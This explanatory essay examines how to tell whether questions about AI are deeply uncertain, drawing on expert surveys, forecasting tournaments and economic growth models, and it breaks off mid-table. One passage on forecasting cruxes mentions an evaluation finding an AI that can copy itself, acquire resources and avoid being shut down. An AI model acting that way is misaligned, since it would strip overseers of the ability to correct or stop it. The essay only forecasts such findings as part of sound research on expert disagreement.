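# How to tell whether a question about AI is deeply uncertain

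## What deep uncertainty means and what a sign of it must show

Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities describe it, or how to value its possible outcomes. The term comes from policy analysis, where researchers have applied it to sustainable development, water supply and transport planning. Many questions about artificial intelligence seem to fit this definition, but not all of them do. The difference matters because the standard way of choosing between risky options requires agreed probabilities.

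Suppose a language model has answered 870 of 1,000 exam questions drawn at random from a large bank. A good estimate of the chance that it will get the next one right is 87%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. That figure summarises the model's record, and anyone who repeats the exercise will get a similar one. Informed people also give percentages for the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, but theirs differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, and they have no thousand past cases to count. It is much less clear what those percentages summarise.

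### Randomness and ignorance

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes variability, which is variation in the thing being predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what people know about it. More research may reduce epistemic uncertainty but may do nothing to reduce variability. In the paper's example, a statistician could compile a precise distribution of the weights of all babies born in Washington, D.C. in 2000. The weight of one baby picked from that list would then be uncertain only because babies vary. But two decades before 2020, the distribution of weights for babies who would be born that year was itself uncertain.

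In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight made a similar point by imagining two people with different knowledge of an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, and the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The second person is uncertain only because the draw is random, and can put the chance of red at 75%. The first, if forced to bet, has to treat the colours as equally likely, but that "fifty-fifty" reflects a lack of information rather than the contents of the urn. Knight added an intermediate case in which a third person may look into the urn but not count the balls, and so can only estimate the proportion. Most judgments about the long-run effects of AI are at best like this third person's estimate.

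Walker and Harremoës's group warn that more research does not always reduce ignorance, because studying a complex process can expose uncertainties that nobody had noticed. A growing literature on a question is therefore weak evidence that the question is becoming tractable.

### Knight's distinction

Knight used the word "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. An insurer cannot predict which house will burn but can estimate how many of ten thousand will. Knight called the remaining cases "uncertainty". In these, the situation is so unusual that no such group exists. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. There is no large group of factories in the same position from which to calculate a frequency.

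Knight acknowledged that the boundary was not sharp. No two houses are exactly alike, and almost every decision resembles some other, so real cases fall at every point between the extremes. Knight also conceded that the manufacturer will form a probability anyway, and will judge how far to trust it. The objection that people can put a probability on anything was already familiar in 1921.

### The three clauses

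Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, gave the definition to which later work in the field keeps returning. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the conceptual model, meaning the relationships among the forces that will shape the future;
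2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in that model;
3. how to value the alternative outcomes.

Any one of these three conditions is enough to make a question deeply uncertain. Knight's distinction covers only the second. The first adds structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which equations or causal links describe a system, rather than about the numbers that go into them. Two economists might accept the same figures for today's AI investment and still disagree about whether AI that does research will speed up its own improvement. The third covers people who agree on a forecast but disagree about how good or bad the outcome would be. They may all expect machines to do most paid work by some date, but some would welcome this and others would dread it.

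Definitions of deep uncertainty differ on whose ignorance and disagreement count. The 2003 wording mentions analysts and the parties to a decision, while RAND's current web page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses "experts or stakeholders". If stakeholders count, a question on which all specialists agree becomes deeply uncertain once an affected group rejects their answer. That may be right for someone who has to get a plan approved. For factual questions about AI, counting only experts is more informative, although who qualifies as an expert on, say, human extinction is open to dispute.

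The definition's two conditions, not knowing and not agreeing, can also occur separately. If ten people are told only that Knight's urn holds red and black balls, and are asked for the chance of drawing red, all ten will probably say one half, although none of them knows anything about the proportions. If instead one person has counted the balls and another refuses to accept the count, the two cannot agree although one of them knows. Both cases satisfy the definition because it joins the conditions with "or", but they call for different remedies. Somebody should check the count in the second case, but nobody has counted the balls in the first.

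### Five levels, and no threshold

*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, places five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. It defines the levels by how much people know about the future world, the model of the system, its outcomes and the weight that stakeholders give to those outcomes. At level 1, the future is clear enough that analysts only change a few inputs slightly to see whether the result changes. At level 2, statistics describes the uncertainty adequately, as in the exam question above.

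Only the upper three levels matter for telling deep uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Analysts might list three futures for AI, in which progress stalls, continues at its present pace, or accelerates sharply. If they can rank these from most to least likely, without attaching numbers, they are at level 3. Walker and colleagues give the example of air traffic forecasts under three assumptions about economic growth, ranked by likelihood. If the analysts can list the futures but not rank them, because they don't know enough about the mechanism or disagree over the order, they are at level 4. At level 5 they cannot produce the list, and know only that any list they wrote would probably be missing something important. Walker and colleagues connect this level with "black swans", extreme events that nothing in past experience pointed to. One of their examples is the 2011 earthquake in Japan and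 the tsunami, nuclear accident and broken supply chains that followed.

The entry links the three-clause definition of deep uncertainty to level 4 of this ladder. But analysts at level 3 have a ranking and no probabilities, so they too "do not know" the distribution if the second clause is read literally. The two texts therefore differ by one level on where deep uncertainty begins, even though Lempert co-wrote both. The number of levels is also a convention. The 2003 paper by Walker and colleagues had only three between the extremes. It described the boundary between statistical and deeper uncertainty in words, as the point where analysts stop using a continuous distribution and start choosing among separate possibilities without assigning them likelihoods.

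The definition does not specify how far apart experts must be, for how long, or how many models must conflict. Lempert, Popper and Calvo Hernandez (2022) come nearest to a sorting rule in *Transportation Planning for Uncertain Times*, a guide for American transport planners. Their table matches well-characterised uncertainty with a single probability distribution and a single system model, deep uncertainty with imprecise or unknown probabilities and several models, and ignorance with unknown probabilities and an unknown model. Taken literally, the table would make a question deeply uncertain if it had two defensible models, and almost any question worth arguing about does. The guide also reprints a long checklist from the professional society for this field, but it is meant to help analysts run a study once they have decided that the uncertainty is deep. A blog article, *Assessing the Strength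 of Knowledge*, offers a rough test in which knowledge counts as weak if it has any one of five features, including expert disagreement, unreliable data and poor models, but it gives no figures either. There appears to be no published checklist that attaches numerical thresholds to any of these terms.

Whether a question is deeply uncertain determines which method an analyst should use. With one trusted probability distribution, the analyst can calculate which option has the best expected result. Without one, according to the 2022 guide by Lempert and colleagues, people who dislike the recommendation will attack its assumptions, and the analyst does better to test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that performs reasonably well in most of them.

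### Some statistical vocabulary

When there is no record of past cases to count, researchers often use elicitation, which means asking people for probabilities, dates or quantities under a set procedure. The procedure might fix the wording of the questions and ask for low, middle and high estimates instead of a single guess. The respondents may be specialists in the subject or superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. That record is good evidence of skill in handling probabilities, but it is harder to say how much of that skill carries over to a question about the year 2100.

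Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are useful for small probabilities, where percentages can hide very large ratios. Suppose one expert says 0.01% and another says 10%. The plain average is just over 5%, and almost all of it comes from the second expert's estimate. A common way of averaging odds, multiplying the two and taking the square root, gives about 0.3%. Both methods are respectable, yet their answers differ by a factor of fifteen.

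Variance is a measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. When several experts each give a central estimate and a range around it, and all count equally, the total variance of their pooled answer splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

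The last term is the between-expert variance. Suppose one expert expects some AI milestone in 2035 and another expects it in 2065, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The average of their own variances is 25. Their central estimates are each 15 years from 2050, which adds 225, so the total is 250 and 90% of it comes from disagreement. If both experts instead expect the milestone in 2050, each with a standard deviation of nearly 16 years, the total is again 250, but none of it comes from disagreement. A chart of the pooled range would look about equally wide in both cases, so it would not show whether the experts disagree or are both very unsure.

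A likelihood ratio, used to weigh evidence, is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying one's earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after the observation.

### From the definition to five signs

Wide and lasting disagreement among experts is a sign taken directly from the words "cannot agree" in the definition. Experts can disagree about the model, the probabilities or the values, and this is the only one of the five signs that directly addresses the definition's clause about values. The disagreement has to last, because specialists who differ at first but converge after exchanging data were able to agree.

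Formal models that contradict each other fall under the first clause. If specialists knew the right equations, they would use them, and a given set of inputs would have one answer. When two models take the same inputs, fit the past about equally well and still give opposite results, nobody knows the right structure. It would be worse if none of the available models were adequate, and comparing them may not reveal this.

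Someone who has counted the balls in the urn will say 75% when asked about red and 25% when asked about black. People without a settled probability have to construct an answer on the spot, partly from cues in the question. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format that leaves the question logically the same. It is therefore evidence that the second clause holds in its "do not know" form.

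The second clause also implies a sign that Knight would have recognised, the lack of a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their frequency to serve as an estimate. Without one, we lack the most common basis for a defensible probability. But Knight noted that the probability of a unique event can still be calculated if its causes are known well enough.

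A near-term proxy is an event that will be settled soon and whose outcome should change beliefs about a distant question. The lack of one is a somewhat different kind of sign, because it bears on whether the other conditions will persist. Rival models and rival probabilities persist as long as no observation favors one over another. If two camps expect exactly the same next five years, every outcome in those years has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither camp has a reason to change its view, and in that sense they "cannot agree".

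Each sign of deep uncertainty can mislead in two ways. A false alarm is a question that has the sign even though informed people, on a closer look, could defend one model, one set of probabilities and one valuation of the outcomes. A missed case is a question that lacks the sign even though informed people could not do so for all three. The eventual outcome doesn't show whether a question was deeply uncertain, because an event with a well-founded 10% probability still happens one time in ten.

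| Sign | How a false alarm arises | How a missed case arises |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, lasting expert disagreement | Experts answered different questions, or one camp ignores good evidence | Experts share an assumption and agree without knowing |
| Contradictory formal models | The modellers used different inputs, or one model already fails against data | Every model leaves out the same cause |
| Answers that shift with wording | Respondents hurry or handle percentages badly, though others know the figure | Respondents repeat a familiar number whatever the wording |
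| No comparable past cases | Known physics allows a calculation, as for a spacecraft on a new route | Past cases abound, but the process behind them has changed |
| No near-term test | A sound probability exists already, as for a fair lottery fifty years away | A test is due, but each camp will explain the result its own way |

A sign is evidence of deep uncertainty only if it is more common among deeply uncertain questions than among others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the five signs appears in 80 of every 100 deeply uncertain questions and in 20 of every 100 others. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it appeared in 70 of every 100 others, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the same person should move only to 53%. Real ratios would be hard to measure, because someone would first have to sort a large set of questions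 into deeply uncertain and not, and the definition offers no agreed way to do that. Multiplying the ratios for several signs can also overstate the evidence, because the signs may share a cause. For example, a lack of past cases can itself make experts disagree and make their answers sensitive to wording, so these three signs together may carry little more information than one.

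## Expert disagreement that is wide and does not shrink

Researchers can collect a hundred expert estimates in a week, but the same estimates can look close together or far apart depending on how the researchers measure spread. A wide spread is also weak evidence of deep uncertainty until the experts have heard one another's reasons.

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of disagreement is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. A quarter of the answers lie below the lower quartile and a quarter lie above the upper one, so this distance covers the middle half of the group. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for the probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The median answer was 10% and the quartiles were 6.7% and 20%, so the upper quartile was about three times the lower. Quartiles leave out extreme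 answers, which helps when someone has mistyped a figure but would also hide a group of one in five experts who expected something quite different from everyone else.

For small probabilities, log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) are more informative than percentages. In base ten, a probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −3, 1% about −2, 25% about −0.5 and 50% zero. Each one-unit increase multiplies the odds by ten. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is about one unit, while the gap between 25% and 25.9%, equal in percentage points, is only about a fiftieth of a unit. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises anyone's log-odds by one unit, wherever they start, so the gap between two people's log-odds measures how much evidence it would take to move one person to the other's view. Percentage points are often better for decisions, because expected losses depend on the probability itself.

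The variance split separates disagreement between experts from each expert's own doubt, which neither scale does. If one economist expects AI to bring annual growth of 2% and another expects 6%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their pooled variance is 4.25, of which 4, or 94%, comes from disagreement. If both instead expect 4%, each with a standard deviation of 2.06 points, the pooled variance is also 4.25, but all of it comes from their own doubt.

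At least one economist in the divided pair is badly wrong, since growth of 2%, as one of them forecasts, would be eight standard deviations from the other's forecast. It makes sense to ask what each of them knows or assumes that the other does not. The two economists who both expect 4% have no such disagreement to explain. A test for expert disagreement would therefore flag only the divided pair, even if both economists in the agreeing pair were guessing.

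### Agreement on the headline, disagreement underneath

Karger and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this split to real forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy as they actually expected it to develop, and then again on the assumption that AI had reached each of three levels by 2030:

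- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant, and can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and autonomous laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

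The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. On average, economists gave them probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

The groups' headline forecasts of annual growth were close. Every group's median was 2.4% or 2.5% for 2025 to 2029, and the medians ranged from 2.5% to 3.0% for 2045 to 2049. Under rapid progress, however, the medians for 2045 to 2049 ranged from 3.5% among economists to 5.3% among the AI specialists from companies and policy institutes. This difference had little effect on the headline forecasts because every group thought rapid progress unlikely, and so gave little weight to the scenario on which they differed most.

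Forecasts of labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are seeking a job, followed the same pattern. The rate is now about 62%. The median economist expected 58.3% in 2050, or 55% under rapid progress. But when Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for rapid progress, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65%. The pooled forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance of a rate below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

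Much of that width comes from individual forecasters' doubt. The table gives the shares of the variance in economists' forecasts that come from differences between forecasters and from differences between scenarios. The two shares overlap slightly. Most of the remaining variance comes from each forecaster's own doubt about what would happen within a given scenario.

| Outcome | Between forecasters, 2030 | Between forecasters, 2050 | Between scenarios, 2030 | Between scenarios, 2050 |
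|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16.4% | 19.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 11.8% | 39.9% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Median household income | 7.0% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Unemployment | 15.5% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 14.3% | 19.1% | 6.1% | 1.9% |

Economists forecasting growth in 2030 are thus more like the pair who both expect 4% than the pair who expect 2% and 6%. Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so a test for disagreement would detect only about a sixth of it. For participation in 2050, the test would detect 40%. The same people answering the same survey can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the outcome and the date.

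Because the between-scenario figures are low, Karger and colleagues conclude that economists mainly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They reject the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The 5% for growth depends on how large an effect the economists expect. If rapid progress has probability *p* and raises expected growth by *d* points over the other scenarios, the between-scenario variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². Based on the economists' medians, *d* is about 1. With *p* at 0.14, the between-scenario variance is about 0.12, or roughly 5% of the total variance of about 2.2. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add five points to growth, with everything else unchanged, the share would have been nearly 60%. The pace of AI matters little to the forecasts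 of people who think that even very capable AI would change growth by only one point. For someone who expects explosive growth from such AI, the pace would be decisive, so Cunningham's claim may still hold for arguments between that person and a typical economist.

People with such views were scarce in the survey. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed it. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, which barely changed the results, but this cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who agreed to take part. They also capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled distributions, although some AI specialists had forecast well above that. The split itself could be distorted if participants imagined different machines under the label "rapid", because some disagreement about AI would then appear as disagreement about economics. It could also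 be distorted because the calculation had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, for which nobody had supplied a full range. Judging by the medians, separating them would raise the between-scenario share for growth to 8% or 9%, which would not change the conclusion.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

The argument that persistent disagreement is informative goes back to a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people must reach the same probability if they start from identical beliefs, update them by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. If two experts have talked at length and still differ, at least one of these conditions has failed. Either someone is reasoning badly, they have not really understood each other, or they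 started from different assumptions. Many philosophers doubt that real people ever share the same starting beliefs. When different starting assumptions cause the disagreement, and no evidence favours one set over another, the experts "cannot agree" in the sense that the definition of deep uncertainty requires.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get forecasters to agree more closely about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on various global dangers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants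 had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Some of this gap may have little to do with AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that tournament participants who feared AI more also tended to fear engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons more, and that estimates moved together even for dangers with no obvious connection. General pessimism or optimism would produce that pattern. The paper suggests that the experts were probably too pessimistic, since superforecasters get regular feedback on their errors and experts often do not. Experts may know of dangers that superforecasters have never considered, but they had months to describe those dangers before the final forecasts. The correlation does not show who was right, because someone with sound reasons to distrust powerful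 technology would also give high estimates for several dangers. It does suggest that people who choose to study a danger may differ from other forecasters in outlook as well as knowledge.

Critics of the tournament said that participants had engaged too little and that few of the experts knew machine learning well. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, and *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in December 2025.

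Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The organisers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Everyone defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

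| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. At the end, the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. Which group agreed more closely at the start also depends on the scale. The sceptics' estimates were within three percentage points of one another, while the concerned group's spanned 61. In odds, the concerned group's estimates spanned a factor of about 45, and the sceptics' about 30 million.

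Even the small convergence had little to do with debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public after GPT-4 was released that spring. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a closing survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group had given. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one gap. The sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many separate things to go right, although they relied on the opposite claim, that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong.

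Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts in general disagree. The tournament's AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 3%, are a better guide to typical opinion, though they too were volunteers. The follow-up adds evidence that the disagreement persists, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. If opponents seldom change each other's minds even when experiments can test their claims, eight weeks of continued disagreement is only modest evidence that a question is deeply uncertain.

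### How much a test question could change

The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 "cruxes". Each asked whether an event would happen, usually by 2030, and the answer should change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

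The question whose answer would narrow the disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while years without one would reassure the concerned participants.

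Rosenberg and colleagues use an example to show how informative the better questions were to one person. A sceptic sees a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that a test event will happen. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average to the original 1%, because anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. For the same reason, someone at 0.1% cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will end up above 1%.

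This rule limits how much any test question can be expected to narrow a disagreement. If two people agree on how likely the test event is, the gap they should expect afterwards is at least as large as the gap today, because each person's average future estimate equals their present one. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show that evidence can't change people's estimates much. An unlikely event could still change someone's estimate a lot, and several surprises together could change it more, but the project did not ask about combinations.

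The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of power-seeking by AI. Questions about near-term economic effects, which attract much of the public argument, were not very informative for either group. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have trusted their peers to notice important news, but their estimates were still not independent, so the views of eleven such people carry less weight than if each had reached a view alone.

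### What the disagreement is about

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and counted severe losses of population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell from about 200 on the original question to about 1.6. Because both the deadline and the list of harms had changed, we can't tell from these answers which change mattered more.

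An expert who says "30%" and another who says "0.1%" may have different harms or deadlines in mind, in which case fixing the wording would remove the disagreement. The follow-up fixed the wording, and the gap remained. Nobody fixes the wording in public debate, but a larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), sorts the sources of disagreement there. It analyses what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and 2026. In the version revised in September 2026, the researchers used several language models to break 1,943 conclusions into premises of five types, pair optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic, and look for the premises on which each pair differed.

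The types of premise correspond fairly well to the clauses of the definition of deep uncertainty:

- **Definitional** premises say what a word means. A clash here is verbal, and translation should resolve it, so it is usually a false alarm.
- **Factual** premises describe the present. Somebody can usually look up the answer, so a clash here is often a false alarm too.
- **Causal** premises say what leads to what. Experts who clash here cannot agree on the model.
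- **Forecasts** say what will happen. Experts who clash here cannot agree on the probabilities.
- **Evaluative** premises say what is good or bad. People who clash here cannot agree on how to value the outcomes.

Factual premises were the most common type in arguments about existential risk, at 39%, but only 19% of the basic disagreements were about facts. Causal claims accounted for 40%, forecasts for 26% and value judgments for 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether anyone could recover from a failure. On jobs, 48% of the basic disagreements were about forecasts and 38% were about causal claims, and the central dispute was whether new work would again replace the old.

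In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, evaluative premises made up a quarter of the premises but a third of the disagreements. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good people should seek. More data about loneliness would not settle that disagreement. However, the sample of opposing arguments was small, and the excess of evaluative disagreement was not statistically significant.

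These percentages come from stated arguments, and people often leave their values unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises from context. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements. The speakers were also guests chosen by one host, and most never debated each other. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration gives some independent support, since months of direct contact between opponents also revealed more conflict over forecasts and causal stories than over morals. If that is right, the disagreement about extinction meets the definition of deep uncertainty mainly through its clauses on models and probabilities.

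Differences in values are easier to see when people have to choose a policy. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and the public made fairly similar economic forecasts, but only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Yet economists expected the guarantee to raise labour force participation as much as any other policy on the list. The two groups may weigh work, cost and the role of government differently, but they may also disagree about side effects they were not asked to forecast.

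### Whether the gap has narrowed

Two months of argument in 2023 is a short test, and AI has changed a great deal since then. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same specialists and superforecasters, so its results can show whether events have narrowed the disagreement that debate did not. In mid-2025 it asked members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The panel repeated the question in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

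Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them narrowed from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved about twice as far. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026, the level that experts already favoured.

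Individual answers changed more than the averages did. After nine months, 74% of respondents were within one level of their first answer, 15% had gone up by more than a level and 11% had gone down by more than a level, while the experts' average had risen by only a fifth of a level. Some of these changes must reflect news that people interpreted in opposite ways, and some are probably the ordinary inconsistency of answering a hard question twice. In either case, the averages of two groups can converge while the individuals in them remain as divided as before.

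Other results from 2026 suggest that people are revising their views of AI's abilities faster than their views of its consequences. Karger and colleagues compared their participants with panel members who answered in February 2026. The panel members thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. The superforecasters also no longer predict later dates than the experts. In spring 2026, their median year for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

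None of this measures the dispute over extinction. Someone can decide that AI will matter as much as electricity or agriculture without changing their estimate of whether it will kill everyone. A narrower gap also doesn't mean that the groups are converging on the truth. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

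## Formal models that give contradictory answers

Economists' formal models also give conflicting answers about what very capable AI would do to the economy, but their assumptions are easier to see than those behind survey answers. Published models differ far more than economists' own forecasts do. Much of this difference arises because the models address different questions, and only the rest is evidence of deep uncertainty.

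### Uncertain inputs and uncertain equations

A formal model is a set of equations that turns inputs into an answer. People may accept the equations and still doubt the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, for example, uses a single model and gives a median arrival year for transformative AI of 2036, 2052 or 2065, depending on whose inputs are used. An analyst can handle this doubt by giving each input a range of values with probabilities, running the model thousands of times on values drawn from those ranges, and reporting the spread of results. If experts dispute a range, they can often collect more data.

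Under structural uncertainty, an analyst has no single model to run. Averaging the rival models' answers requires a weight for each model, and experts who cannot agree on the right equations seldom have a record they could use to estimate the weights. Contradictory model structures are therefore strong evidence of deep uncertainty. A wide range of answers is only weak evidence if it comes entirely from uncertain inputs.

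### Estimates 250 times apart

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting, which says that the gain in an economy's productivity is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. With invented figures, a saving of 14% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy would raise productivity by 0.7%. Acemoglu took the shares and savings from existing studies. The first draft, from 2024, estimated that total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) would rise by at most 0.71% over ten years, and a later version lowered this to 0.66%. Both are about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn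 and have a clear measure of success.

Karger and colleagues compare this figure with several others. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, is similarly cautious. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect more, as does the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The economist Anton Korinek models an economy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms the vast majority of workers.

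| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | AI's addition to productivity growth | Long run | Under 0.04 points a year |
| Acemoglu | AI's addition to total factor productivity growth | Ten years | About 0.07 points a year |
| OECD | AI's addition to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI's addition to total factor productivity growth | Ten years | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year |
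| Korinek | All productivity growth | After AGI | Could exceed 18% a year |

Korinek's figure is more than 250 times Acemoglu's, but the two don't contradict each other because the economists were answering different questions. Acemoglu estimated what AI similar to today's would add over a decade. Korinek worked out how fast productivity could grow once machines can do almost everything people are paid to do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise attributes the range of growth estimates partly to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it.

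Even estimates for the same decade can differ for reasons unrelated to the models' structure. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and reached an estimate about ten times as high. Their disagreement with him is mostly about inputs, so better data on which tasks AI can profitably do should narrow it.

### One equation, three elasticities

A small example isolates the structural part. Suppose output *Y* combines machine work *M* and human work *L* in equal shares:

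*Y* = (½*M*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one kind of work replaces the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of machine work by raising the ratio of machine to human work by 0.5%. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of (*M* × *L*). Machine work and human work both start at 1, so output starts at 1. Then machine work grows while human work stays at 1.

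| Elasticity | Output at *M* = 2 | Output at *M* = 100 | Output at *M* = 10,000 | Machines' share of income at *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
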